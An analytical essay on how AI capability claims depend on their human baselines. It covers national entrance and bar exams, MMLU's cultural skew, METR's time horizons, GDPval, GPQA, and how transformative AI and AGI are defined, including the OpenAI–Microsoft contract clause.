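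In 2016 the robot scored 525 out of 950 on a mock Center Test, 14 points more than the year before. DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016) reported that its deviation value still fell slightly, to 57.1, because the students had done better. The earlier value was 57.8, according to University Journal. If the scores were normally distributed, the robot dropped from about the 78th percentile to the 76th. The two tests were different, so the extra 14 points don't prove that the robot had improved.

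The comparison group also changed from subject to subject. In mathematics the robot reached a deviation value of 76.2, which put it in roughly the top half percent of the 1,168 science candidates who took a mock of the University of Tokyo's own exam. In physics it reached 59.0, in about the top fifth of the 264,604 candidates who took a mock Center Test. The mathematics candidates were a much narrower group, made up of students preparing for Japan's most selective university. Fujitsu also says that people had to help set up the physics simulations, whereas the mathematics program worked from the text of the problems without help.

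These scores would have been enough for many Japanese universities but not for the University of Tokyo, and the institute gave up that goal in November 2016. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require a grasp of meaning "in a broad spectrum". Work on single subjects continued. By 2019 a version of the robot had scored 185 points on the Center Test's English paper, a deviation value of 64.1, according to the National Institute of Informatics (2019).

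General-purpose language models have since far exceeded the original target. In 2026 the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave three of them that year's University of Tokyo entrance exams, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large exam-preparation school, marked the written answers. On the Science III track, which leads to medicine and is the hardest to enter, GPT-5.2 scored 503 out of 550 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 496. The best human candidate scored 453, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower but passed on every track. ChatGPT got all 120 marks in mathematics for science candidates, up from 38 in LifePrompt's experiment a year earlier, as Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reported.

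Nagase, a rival exam-preparation company, ran its own test on the days of the exam, before answers could spread online. Its *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) reports that all three models scored more than 80% on the university's own papers. Successful candidates usually need about 60% of the combined total from those papers and the national test. Nagase ranked Claude first and GPT-5.2 last, the reverse of LifePrompt's order. The companies used different versions of Claude and Gemini, and Nagase wrote its own marking scheme. The ranking of the leading models therefore changed between two tests based on the same year's exam, but all of them passed in both.

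Models in China improved just as quickly. In 2024 the Shanghai AI Lab gave seven models the gaokao papers in three subjects and didn't tell the markers that the candidates were machines. The best model, from Alibaba, scored 303 out of 420, and every model failed mathematics, where the top mark was 75 out of 150, according to Yicai Global's *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China’s College Entrance Math Test*. A year later, ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) reported that the company's own model scored 683 out of 750 on the humanities track and 648 on the science track. Both totals were above past admission thresholds for most universities in Project 985, a Chinese government programme for leading universities. The science total rose to 676 when the company replaced blurry diagrams with clearer ones. ByteDance had an obvious interest in the result,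 although two experienced exam markers graded the anonymous written answers.

Yangcheng Evening News tested eight models on the 2026 papers and had two teachers mark the written answers blind. An American model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a Chinese one, iFlytek's Spark X2, tied for first on the science track with 708 out of 750. That put them among the top candidates whose scores Guangdong province does not publish.

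The marks the models lost show how much of a school exam concerns a particular syllabus. One essay lost a mark for being 1,228 characters long, and another lost marks partly for using stock examples about the pandemic and disaster relief. In mathematics, Spark X2 got 15 out of 17 on one of the hardest problems because it used a symbol from university mathematics. A professional mathematician might lose the same marks. The deduction makes sense if the examiners want to know whether a pupil has learned the school course, but it is weak evidence of mathematical ability or the lack of it.

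JEE Advanced, the second stage of India's Joint Entrance Examination, selects students for the Indian Institutes of Technology and is open only to the top 250,000 candidates from the first stage. ByteDance gave the 2025 paper to several models as images, asked each question five times and applied the official deductions for wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 336.2 out of 360, according to Outlook Business, and the best human candidate in India scored 332. ByteDance's own model also scored highly enough for the national top ten and answered every mathematics question correctly in all five runs.

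### One bar exam score and four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 on the written half.

The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported. Martínez found that it matched an unofficial chart from an Illinois exam held in February. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. The median score, converted to the scale of the Uniform Bar Exam, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's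 rank against other groups of candidates.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeating | about 90th percentile | | |
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

For first-time candidates, Martínez estimated a normal distribution of scores from official statistics. To compare GPT-4 only with those who passed, one removes everyone below the pass mark. If F(s) is the share of first-timers who score below s, and c is the pass mark, the new percentile is

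(F(s) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)).

If 27% of first-time takers fail, a model that outscores 62% of all first-time takers outscores (62 − 27)/(100 − 27), or about 48%, of those who pass. Martínez gives 48% in one place and 45% in another.

GPT-4's percentile on the American bar exam fell by more than 40 points when it was compared with different groups of test-takers, four in all, although its score stayed the same. A percentile claim can therefore mislead even about people in one state, and naming the country of the reference population would not have prevented the dispute over GPT-4's percentile.

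The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Part of the disagreement is about what the percentile is for. Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that the most accurate comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Even people who pass are an imperfect stand-in for lawyers, because they have just spent months revising. Many lawyers with twenty years' experience would probably do worse if they sat the exam tomorrow.

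Changing the comparison group did not affect whether GPT-4 had passed, because states set the pass mark in points. Martínez also questioned how the researchers had graded the written half, where a lower mark would have reduced the score itself.

### Auditing a benchmark made from exams

Developers rarely rely on one exam. For several years their standard measure was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English covering 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Developers often translated it by machine to test models in other languages, so the Swahili or Korean version still included questions about American history and law.

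Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, examined how much local knowledge the questions require, using a sample of 50 from every subject, 2,850 in all. At least three of their 200 annotators read each question and marked whether a correct answer depended on knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. By majority vote on each question, they labelled 28% of the sample culturally sensitive.

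Of those questions that needed cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 4% South Asian culture. Almost three quarters of the questions about Western culture were about the United States. Of those that needed geographical knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. All the questions in one subject, on moral judgments, were included because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

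The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science, technology and mathematics, and 19 of the 350 medical questions qualified. The overall figure of 28% therefore depends on the mix of subjects. Singh and colleagues weighted every subject equally, whereas the full test has many more questions in some subjects than in others.

They then tested 14 models from 2024 in 42 languages and compared the models' rankings on each kind of question with their rankings on the whole sample. On culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, moving a total of 7.3 places. On the other questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving a total of 3.7 places. Models that changed rank on the sensitive questions typically moved one place, although some moved as many as five in Malagasy.

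Singh and colleagues interpret this as distortion from Western-centred content, but two other explanations could account for part of it. The first is sample size. There were only 792 sensitive questions, against 2,058 others. If a model gets 70% right, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points on the smaller set and 1.0 on the larger, so models with similar ability are more likely to swap places by chance on the smaller set. The larger set also makes up most of the comparison sample, so its ranking could hardly differ much from that sample's. The second explanation is subject matter. More than half of the sensitive questions came from the humanities, while 45% of the others came from science and mathematics. A model that is better at the humanities than at science and mathematics would rank higher on the sensitive questions and lower on the others even if culture made no difference.

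Exams from different countries also tend to rank models in a similar order. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared scores on six exam-style benchmarks, including MMLU and two broad Chinese counterparts, C-Eval and CMMLU. Every pair among five of the benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.7. The sixth, GAOKAO-Bench, which uses real gaokao questions, correlated positively with the rest but less consistently. Even with correlations of this size, models with neighbouring ranks on one exam can change places on another. The correlations also don't show that the exams are equally hard, since two exams can rank models in the same order even if twice as many models pass one as the other.

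Another response is to build tests from local exams instead of translating American ones. *ParamBench* (2025) uses Hindi questions from India's civil service exam and from the test that qualifies people to teach at university, and describes an earlier set, MILU, with more than 80,000 questions in 11 languages. *IndicEval* (2026) draws on the civil service exam, the JEE and the entrance exam for medical schools, and tests models in two languages. These tests can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of India that a Hindi translation of MMLU would miss. But they are as local as the American questions they replace, so their scores aren't comparable with MMLU scores.

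### Language, local law and the pass mark

Professional licences raise a harder problem, because licensing exams for doctors or lawyers may differ between countries in their language, the law or practice they cover, and their pass mark. A report that a model passed in one country and failed in another doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

Giving a model the same questions in two languages isolates the effect of language. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) did this with JEE Advanced questions in English and Hindi. GPT-5 answered 7.0% of them correctly only in English and 3.6% only in Hindi, a net advantage of 3.4 percentage points for English. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in Hindi, by a net 3.7 points. Some of these inconsistencies may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts in one language. The openly downloadable Llama 4 models had a clearer advantage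 in English, of about 8 points.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 national exams in electrical and computer engineering with results on a matched English version, and also found that language had only a small effect. But Hindi and Persian have plenty of text for models to learn from. Singh and colleagues found that models did worse in languages with little such text, such as Igbo and Nyanja, and that their scores varied about twice as much. A licensing exam in one of those languages could give a quite different result from the same exam in English.

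Japan's bar exam illustrates the effect of local law on machine scores. Its multiple-choice part covers constitutional, civil and criminal law and is worth 175 points. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports the scores of a small open model that runs on a single graphics card. On the 2026 exam, the model scored 88 from memory and 104 with a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents for relevant text. The pass mark was 99, so retrieval added 16 points, more than the 11 the model needed to pass. This suggests the model lacked knowledge of Japanese law more than the ability to reason about it, though the documents may also have helped in other ways. The gain was larger on the 2019 to 2023 exams, but these had been public for years.

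The pass mark in the same exam was 93 in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 99 in 2026. A score of 88 would have passed only in 2025. The standard may have stayed the same, because some papers are harder than others, but both the raw score and the verdict are hard to interpret without the pass mark.

Passing scores can also correspond to very different ranks among human candidates. The Japanese model's 104 was well below the average of 118.1 among all human candidates in 2026, whereas GPT-4's American score was above the median of first-time candidates. Both results could be described as passing the bar, except that Japanese candidates must also reach 40% in every subject and pass essay papers. The contrast doesn't show that Japan's exam is harder for machines, because the two AI systems are very different. Testing that would require giving one model both exams, each in both languages, and reporting how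 far it was from each pass mark.

Medicine may vary less between countries than law, which differs by design. *Global MMLU* found that about 5% of its medical questions needed cultural or regional knowledge. However, these questions tested medical knowledge, and a doctor also has to know which drugs are available locally, when to refer a patient and what the law allows.

### After the models pass

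Exams from different countries gave conflicting impressions of AI for a while. In 2023 GPT-4 passed an American bar exam. In 2024 its successor GPT-4o failed gaokao mathematics, and ChatGPT failed the University of Tokyo's exams, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. An American reader could have concluded that AI had reached a professional level, and a Chinese reader that it could not pass school mathematics. Much of this conflict came from comparing law with mathematics, so it would also have arisen between two American exams in those subjects.

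By 2026 the conflict had disappeared for the strongest models. They outscore the best human candidates on the Tokyo exam and JEE Advanced, and rank near the top of millions of candidates on the gaokao. With scores this high, comparing them with Japanese, Chinese or Indian school-leavers gives the same result. The conflict remains for smaller models, which are cheaper to run. On the JEE questions in *mmJEE-Eval*, the leading models answered 67–79% correctly in both languages, and the open models 2–36%.

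High totals can conceal weaknesses that would be strange in a person. GPT-5.2 beat the best human candidate on Tokyo's humanities track, 452 points to 434, yet scored only 25% in world history. The markers found that it had the knowledge but connected it poorly. Gemini scored 80% on the same paper, so this isn't a general limit of language models. In Nagase's test, the models tended to summarise historical documents when the examiners wanted an account of the period in the proper terms. Claude worked out the equations for a region that candidates had to draw, but couldn't produce the drawing, which is the easy part for most students who get that far.

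Someone who knows only the total score would expect the model to be a better historian than it is, and a competent draughtsman. Adding exams from more countries would not fix this, because they would mostly test similar skills under similar conditions. Martínez similarly objects that the bar exam's tasks, especially the multiple-choice questions, are not what practising lawyers do. To find out whether a model can do a lawyer's work, evaluators would have to give the model and lawyers the same assignments from legal practice.

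## Graduates of leading universities and experienced professionals as the human baseline

Several organisations already give AI systems and working professionals the same assignments. Their best-known figures come from comparisons with software engineers (mostly graduates of famous universities), veterans of American industries, online freelancers, and scientists with doctorates.

### METR's time horizon

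METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, counted in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, t. An AI then attempts the same tasks several times each. It succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits this pattern with the curve

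p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the AI's chance of success, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on a task that takes the testers two hours. The AI itself usually finishes much sooner.

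The original tasks took people from one second to 30 hours. A typical short task, picking out a particular type of file in a list of four, takes about three seconds, and a typical long one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in November 2026 METR put the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with the doubling time down to 3.6 months.

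The testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That description leaves out which countries they come from. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that METR found the 140 testers for its largest set of tasks mainly through its employees' professional network. For the shortest tasks, METR's employees timed themselves.

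Kwa and colleagues think their testers are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times and so makes AI horizons look shorter. But the testers were also new to each task, which lengthens the times. On some real problems from METR's own code, for example, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI systems did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

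### If slower people had done the timing

If METR had recruited other professionals who took exactly twice as long on every task, every t in the formula would double while the AI's successes and failures stayed the same, so the fitted h would double too. A two-hour horizon would become a four-hour horizon. The horizon would still double every 3.6 months, because multiplying every value by two doesn't change the growth rate.

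The speed of the human baseline shifts the date on which an AI reaches a given horizon by one doubling time for each factor of two. Kwa and colleagues take 167 hours as a month of work. If the longest horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in about seven months. If the people timed were half as fast, today's horizon would be 80 hours and the wait about four months. If they were five times as fast, which is roughly the smallest lead that METR's maintainers had over its contractors, today's horizon would be 8 hours and the wait about sixteen months.

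So the choice of professionals could move this forecast by a year or more. An error in the growth rate matters more over longer periods. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon would take 4.8 years to grow from 39 minutes to a month. Halving the starting horizon would have added 0.6 years, and a doubling time twice as long would have added 4.8 years.

### When the slowdown varies by task

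The growth rate stays the same with a different group of testers only if the new group is slower by the same factor on short and long tasks. Suppose that, by METR's timings, AI progresses from a 1-hour to a 16-hour horizon in 16 months. The table shows how the same progress would look with other groups' timings.

| Group that does the timing | 1-hour task takes | 16-hour task takes | Doublings in 16 months | Doubling time |
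|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's testers | 1 hour | 16 hours | 4 | 4 months |
| Half as fast on everything | 2 hours | 32 hours | 4 | 4 months |
| Half as fast on the long task only | 1 hour | 32 hours | 5 | 3.2 months |
| Half as fast on the short task only | 2 hours | 16 hours | 3 | 5.3 months |

Something like the last row happened when Kwa and colleagues tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. METR's contractors, who had no such experience, took about 33 minutes on problems estimated at about 4 minutes, but only slightly longer than estimated on problems put at about two hours. From the easier problems to the harder ones, the annotators' estimates therefore doubled about five times, while the contractors' times doubled about twice. Measured with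 the annotators' estimates, AI horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues attribute the faster growth partly to the difference between the estimates and the contractors' times, though they checked only six problems.

Witkin expects the opposite pattern. He argues that METR's sample has too few specialists. With more of them, he says, the measured length of the "long" tasks might fall sharply while that of the short ones hardly changed, which would make AI progress look slower. He could be right, but the little available evidence points the other way. On METR's own code, too, familiarity helped most with the quick jobs. Contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers on problems that maintainers fixed in five minutes, but only five to six times as long on one that took maintainers twenty. Knowing a particular codebase is different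 from being a specialist in a field, though, so Witkin's prediction still needs to be tested directly.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and an error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger engineers remains untested. If it did, its times for long tasks are too short for a typical tester, as in the third row of the table, and AI has progressed faster than the graph shows.

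Changing the tasks has affected the results at least as much as changing the treatment of the human baseline. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when the task set grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning. The human baseline also varied in that study. The times for one mathematics contest were estimates for an American student among roughly the top 250 in the country, and the very best students would have been faster.

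The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so a tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the reason may be that testers on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People used to METR's set-up would presumably have been quicker on those tasks.

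The testers' backgrounds matter less for the strongest models, because few of the longest tasks have been timed. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds tasks with even longer estimated times. For the longest tasks, the reference point is therefore largely someone's judgment of how long an expert would need.

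### Industry veterans, freelancers and scientists

GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US output. The team chose occupations that pay large total wages and consist mostly of work on a computer. Professionals with 14 years' experience on average wrote tasks based on their own jobs and produced a finished piece of work for each. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared an AI's work with the human's without knowing which was which.

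An Indian or Nigerian version would start from different industries. Agriculture would count for more, although the restriction to computer work would exclude most farming in any country. The larger differences would probably be within occupations. An American accountant's work, for example, depends on American tax rules.

The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), contains 240 projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis, mostly supplied by freelancers who had done them for pay. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. This baseline is less tied to one country than the other professional baselines discussed here, because it doesn't depend on a university or job title and online freelancing is international. In October 2025, the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.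 In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A second freelancer given the same instructions wouldn't score 100%, so 41.3% shouldn't be read as a mark out of a hundred. If two freelancers are equally good, each will match or beat the other at least half the time, and the exact share depends on how often they tie. A score a little above 50% could therefore mean parity with the people in the sample. The same AI would score higher against cheaper or less experienced freelancers.

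GPQA is the source of many claims that AI has reached "PhD level". Rein and colleagues (2023) hired people who had or were studying for doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry to write its difficult multiple-choice questions. Others from the same field answered 65% correctly. The "non-experts", who had similar qualifications in a different field, got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, after spending more than half an hour per question with web access.

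When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it recruited people with PhDs to answer the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. They averaged about 70%, and o1 did better. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, but "PhD-level" soon became a general description of AI models. The label is misleading because most people with PhDs would do badly on the two thirds of the test outside their own field. It fits a specialist answering questions in one field, whereas a model that beats specialists in all three fields has done something a typical PhD can't do.

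| Measure | People | Origin of the tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Engineers, most from top-100 universities | Mostly self-contained software tasks | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Professionals with long experience | Computer work in large US industries | GPT-5.2: as good or better in 70.9% of comparisons (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers | Paid freelance projects | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% of projects (November 2026) |
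| GPQA Diamond | Scientists with PhDs | Questions written by scientists | Gemini 3 Pro: 91.9% correct (November 2025) |

OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since the GDPval and GPQA results. The differences between the rows can't be attributed to the people, because the tasks differ at least as much. A smaller test used another reference point, the standard an organisation expects of its own employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met that standard. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a hypothetical median AI researcher working without AI help, and a language model estimated how long that researcher would take.

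### What benchmark reports leave out

METR is unusually open about its testers. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks in which an AI answers questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of these, 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, so a reader can't tell whether "human accuracy" comes from a large sample or from two students. One report stated a time limit and one the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues recorded how benchmark developers recruited people but published no tally of the participants' education or nationality. They point out that a study may have been careful even if its report left out such details.

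They then ran their own experiment, with 100 people in the main online group, all living in the US and fluent in English. Participants answered 67% of questions correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition and 6 scored higher than people in the second. Whether the other seven models outperformed people therefore depended on the viewing conditions, even though the participants came from the same population.

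Kang and colleagues' participants fell short of some published baselines under every condition. On one benchmark, the published human accuracy was about 99%, but their participants reached 61% at best, on a sample of the questions with fewer answer choices. Small details in large images may have been impossible to see on a fixed screen. A researcher comparing a Brazilian baseline with a published American one could easily mistake this kind of gap for a difference between countries. Better reporting would at least let readers see such mistakes.

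### The case for elite testers

The practical argument for recruiting highly competent people is that they produce usable times. If a beginner gives up after three hours, nobody learns how long the task takes. Even METR's testers failed often. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the testers' own 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, though they consider this artificially low because the pay encouraged people to abandon hard tasks and start new ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI with the success rates people actually achieved. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raised AI horizons by 28–47%. A less skilled group would fail more often, and the result would depend even more on how one counted the failures.

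Another argument for this baseline is that people often want to know whether AI can replace skilled workers. An employer deciding between an engineer and an AI needs to know how the AI compares with engineers, not with the average adult. This is a good reason to recruit professionals, but it doesn't quite support using the ones METR chose, because they were new to the code and the worker an AI would replace usually knows it already. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of an established professional's work.

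Neither argument justifies a claim about humans in general. In their summary, Kwa and colleagues define the horizon by the time "humans typically take", and news reports repeat the phrase. Witkin objects to generalising "to the entire species from a few of your LinkedIn connections". He is right about the wording. Most adults couldn't do the eight-hour programming task in a month, so for them it has no completion time.

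Compared with a random sample of adults, AI systems would have passed "human level" at programming years earlier, so the elite sample does not in itself exaggerate what AI can do. The exaggeration comes from treating a week of programming as equivalent to a week of any human work. Software and similar fields supply nearly all the tasks, and a computer can check most of the answers. METR's November update also included work that requires more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them to be useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Testers from more countries would not have changed those results unless they had also brought different work.

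The tasks require skill, such as the ability to write code for graphics chips. A degree from a top-100 university confers prestige, which recruiters use as a sign of skill when they can't observe it directly. That sign can be unreliable. In GPQA, people with equivalent degrees scored 65% on questions in their field and 34% on questions outside it. Company safety policies that describe people by their degrees also use credentials as a substitute for measured skill.

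METR counts only the times of people who completed the task, so they all had enough skill to do it, whatever university they attended. A university's prestige can still affect the result by influencing who is invited. An equally good engineer from a little-known university in Peru may never hear about the job, though leaving such engineers out changes the time horizons only if they work at a different speed. METR could check this by giving a short programming test to applicants from many universities and countries, then timing those who passed. If people with the same test score took equally long, knowing which university they attended would not help predict their speed.

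## Economic and historical reference points for transformative AI

Definitions of transformative AI compare AI with a past upheaval or with the work that an economy pays for, so they do not need human testers. Most of them refer to the whole world, but they can still reflect particular places. The Industrial Revolution, the best-known upheaval, began in Britain, and how people make a living differs between economies.

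### Definitions based on effects

Alongside the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution, Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a more detailed definition. An AI qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned over half of its wages.
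- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that drives the transition itself.

Karnofsky thought an AI that met the detailed definition would very probably meet the simple one too, though neither strictly implies the other. Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who came across the simple definition misunderstood it.

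Other researchers quantify the change, using thresholds such as growth of 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in under three years at 30%. Each country's growth counts in proportion to its share of world output. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 111% in a year while the rest grew by 3%, world growth would reach 30%. The same boom in a country with 1% of world output would bring world growth to only about 4%.

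*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, divides transformative AI into three grades. All three require a "practically irreversible" change, meaning one that no motivated group could undo even with the necessary knowledge and resources.

| Grade | Change that the AI could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly in one domain, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
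| Transformative | In most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also in the main measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Some of these comparisons depend more on place than others. Nuclear weapons changed the position of countries that never owned any, and the agricultural revolution began independently in several parts of the world. Electricity, however, reached some places generations later than others, and hundreds of millions of people still have none at home. Whether AI has become "as important as electricity" may therefore depend on whose life one has in mind.

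### When industrialisation reached different regions

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the Industrial Revolution in Britain, from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, but also use the name for the lasting economic growth that followed. *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* (Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson, 2012) uses figures for manufacturing or industrial output to determine when industry spread to poorer regions. It counts a country as having joined the "modern industrial growth club" once this output has grown by an average of more than 5% a year over ten years.

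| Region | Rapid growth began | Countries in the club by 1938 | By 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern and eastern Europe | 1870s | 50% | 63% |
| Latin America | 1870s | 24% | 56% |
| Asia | After 1890 | 15% | 31% |
| Middle East and North Africa | Between the world wars | 6% | 44% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Between the world wars | 2% | 14% |

Some of these dates are probably too late. Bénétrix and colleagues treated countries without data as outside the club, and 43% of the countries that joined did so exactly ten years after their records begin, the earliest date the method allows. The percentages are also shares of countries, not of people. Only 10% of Asian countries had joined by 1913, but they included China and Japan. Counting everyone in China as industrialised would also be misleading, because its factories were at first mostly on the southeast coast, as O'Rourke and Williamson note.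 India's were in ports such as Calcutta and Bombay.

Countries industrialized at different speeds as well as at different times. Industrial output in Britain, Germany and the US grew by an average of 3.1–3.4% a year between 1870 and 1913. In Asia it grew by over 8% a year between 1950 and 1973, partly because latecomers could import machinery that others had already developed. Output doubles in about 21 years at the slower rate and nine at the faster one. A reader who knows British history may therefore imagine that a transition "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" would take a century, while a reader in Seoul may imagine one that fits within their parents' lifetime.

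A transition can begin locally and matter globally. Williamson (2017) describes how the early growth of industry in Britain, north-western Europe and North America left the rest of the world non-industrial or even losing industry, with profound economic, military and geopolitical consequences. By the mid-19th century, the poorer regions mainly exported commodities to the industrial leaders. An Indian hand weaver could lose customers to British mills before any modern mill opened in Bombay, so a count of Indian factories would have missed this effect of the Industrial Revolution.

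Karnofsky's simple definition of transformative AI covers AI that "precipitates" a transition, so an AI that started one in California would qualify even if the transition took decades to spread. A forecaster who waits until most countries have changed would give a later date than one who uses this definition, and judging by the spread of industry, the gap could exceed a century. The two could agree about what AI can do and how fast it will spread, but they would be dating different stages of the same process.

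### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2019 contract with Microsoft, later released as a court exhibit, used almost the same words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition doesn't specify a country, so applying it requires choosing an economy, as OpenAI did when it drew GDPval's occupations from large US industries.

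For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI.

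The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that, under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to it run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032. Willison reads the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

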